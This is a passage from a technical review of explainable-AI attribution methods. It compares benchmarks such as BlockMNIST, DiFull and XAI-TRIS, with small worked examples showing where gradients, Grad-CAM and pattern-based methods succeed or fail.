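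This effect can occur even in a linear model. Suppose each block is a single pixel, equal to the label y (1 or −1) if it contains the digit and 0 otherwise. The model x₁ + x₂ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) whether the digit is on top or on the bottom. If the digit is always on top, x₂ is always zero and x₁ alone is enough, so training that keeps the weights small gives a gradient of (1, 0).

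BlockMNIST tests association, meaning which block determines the label in a particular image. The leaking gradient is true to the function, because changing the empty block would change the output. In the linear example, input-times-gradient returns (y, 0), which marks the digit only because the other block is exactly zero.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, greatly reduced the leakage. A small nonlinear model can show this effect, but a linear one can't, because its gradient is the same for every image. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by 0.2. On the image (1, 0), this lowers the output of x₁ + x₂ from 1 to 0.6. If the model instead ignores pixel values between −0.2 and 0.2, and rescales the rest so that 0.2 counts as 0 and 1 still counts as 1, the attack lowers the output only to 0.75, because changing the empty pixel has no effect.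 The gradient changes from (1, 1) to (1.25, 0), which marks only the digit. The attribution method is the same for both models, so the cleaner map reflects a change in the function.

### Regions that can't affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) build the known answer into the network. They arrange several photographs in a grid. In their DiFull setting, the network processes each cell separately, and the score being explained depends on only one of them. Any attribution to another cell is therefore an error, whatever the network has learned. This directly tests whether attributions are faithful to the function the network computes, using trained convolutional networks and real photographs.

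For many methods, the result follows from the definition. The partial derivatives are exactly zero in a disconnected cell, so the gradient, input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients all give it zero. Occlusion does too, because covering that cell doesn't change the score. Guided Backprop also passes, since its backward signal can't reach the cell.

Grad-CAM can fail because it averages the gradient over the whole feature map. Suppose a late feature map has two cells, with activations 2 and 3, and the score equals the first activation. The gradient is (1, 0), which averages to 0.5. Multiplying the activations by this average gives (1, 1.5), so the cell that can't affect the score receives the higher attribution.

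However, passing DiFull is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because the correct answer is known only for the disconnected cells. A method could assign random scores within the connected cell and still pass. Guided Backprop's perfect result is therefore compatible with the evidence that it mostly ignores the later layers.

### Where the tests agree and where they clash

The nonlinear tests mostly extend the linear result on association. Common attribution methods often highlight features unrelated to the label, and correlated noise makes this worse. These papers are not all independent evidence, because Haufe, who also introduced the pattern for linear models, is an author of the linear benchmark, XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal and the studies of whitening and salience. BlockMNIST comes from a different group and reaches a compatible conclusion using a different method.

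Different tests favor different remedies. PatternNet is nearly perfect on the linear benchmark and the best method on XOR, but it does poorly when the shape's position varies. Partial regression is the only transformation that works in the two-feature theory, but it is one of the weakest in practice. Edge detectors beat most methods on sharp tetrominoes but do badly on diffuse lesions when only the top scores are counted. A remedy may therefore do best on one test only because it suits that test's images.

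Some disagreements between tests come from the choice of standard. The gradient passes DiFull by definition and falls short on the linear benchmark, and both results are correct. A pattern could pass the linear benchmark and fail DiFull. If two cells of a DiFull grid always showed the same kind of animal, the pixels of the disconnected cell would vary with the output, and a pattern computed over the whole grid would give them non-zero scores.

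It is also unclear how well the results apply to ordinary photographs. Clark and colleagues advise caution about their rigid task, because the networks needed such a strong signal that the shapes stand out far more than most real objects. *Feature salience* raises the same concern about artificial lesions, which may make methods that respond to anything conspicuous look better than they are. It calls for benchmarks whose informative features blend into the background. PatternLocal needs images that are roughly aligned, like brain scans but unlike holiday pictures. The watermark study uses real photographs, but the researchers controlled only the watermark. They don't know which pixels of a cat the network should use, so the right answer is known for only part of the image.
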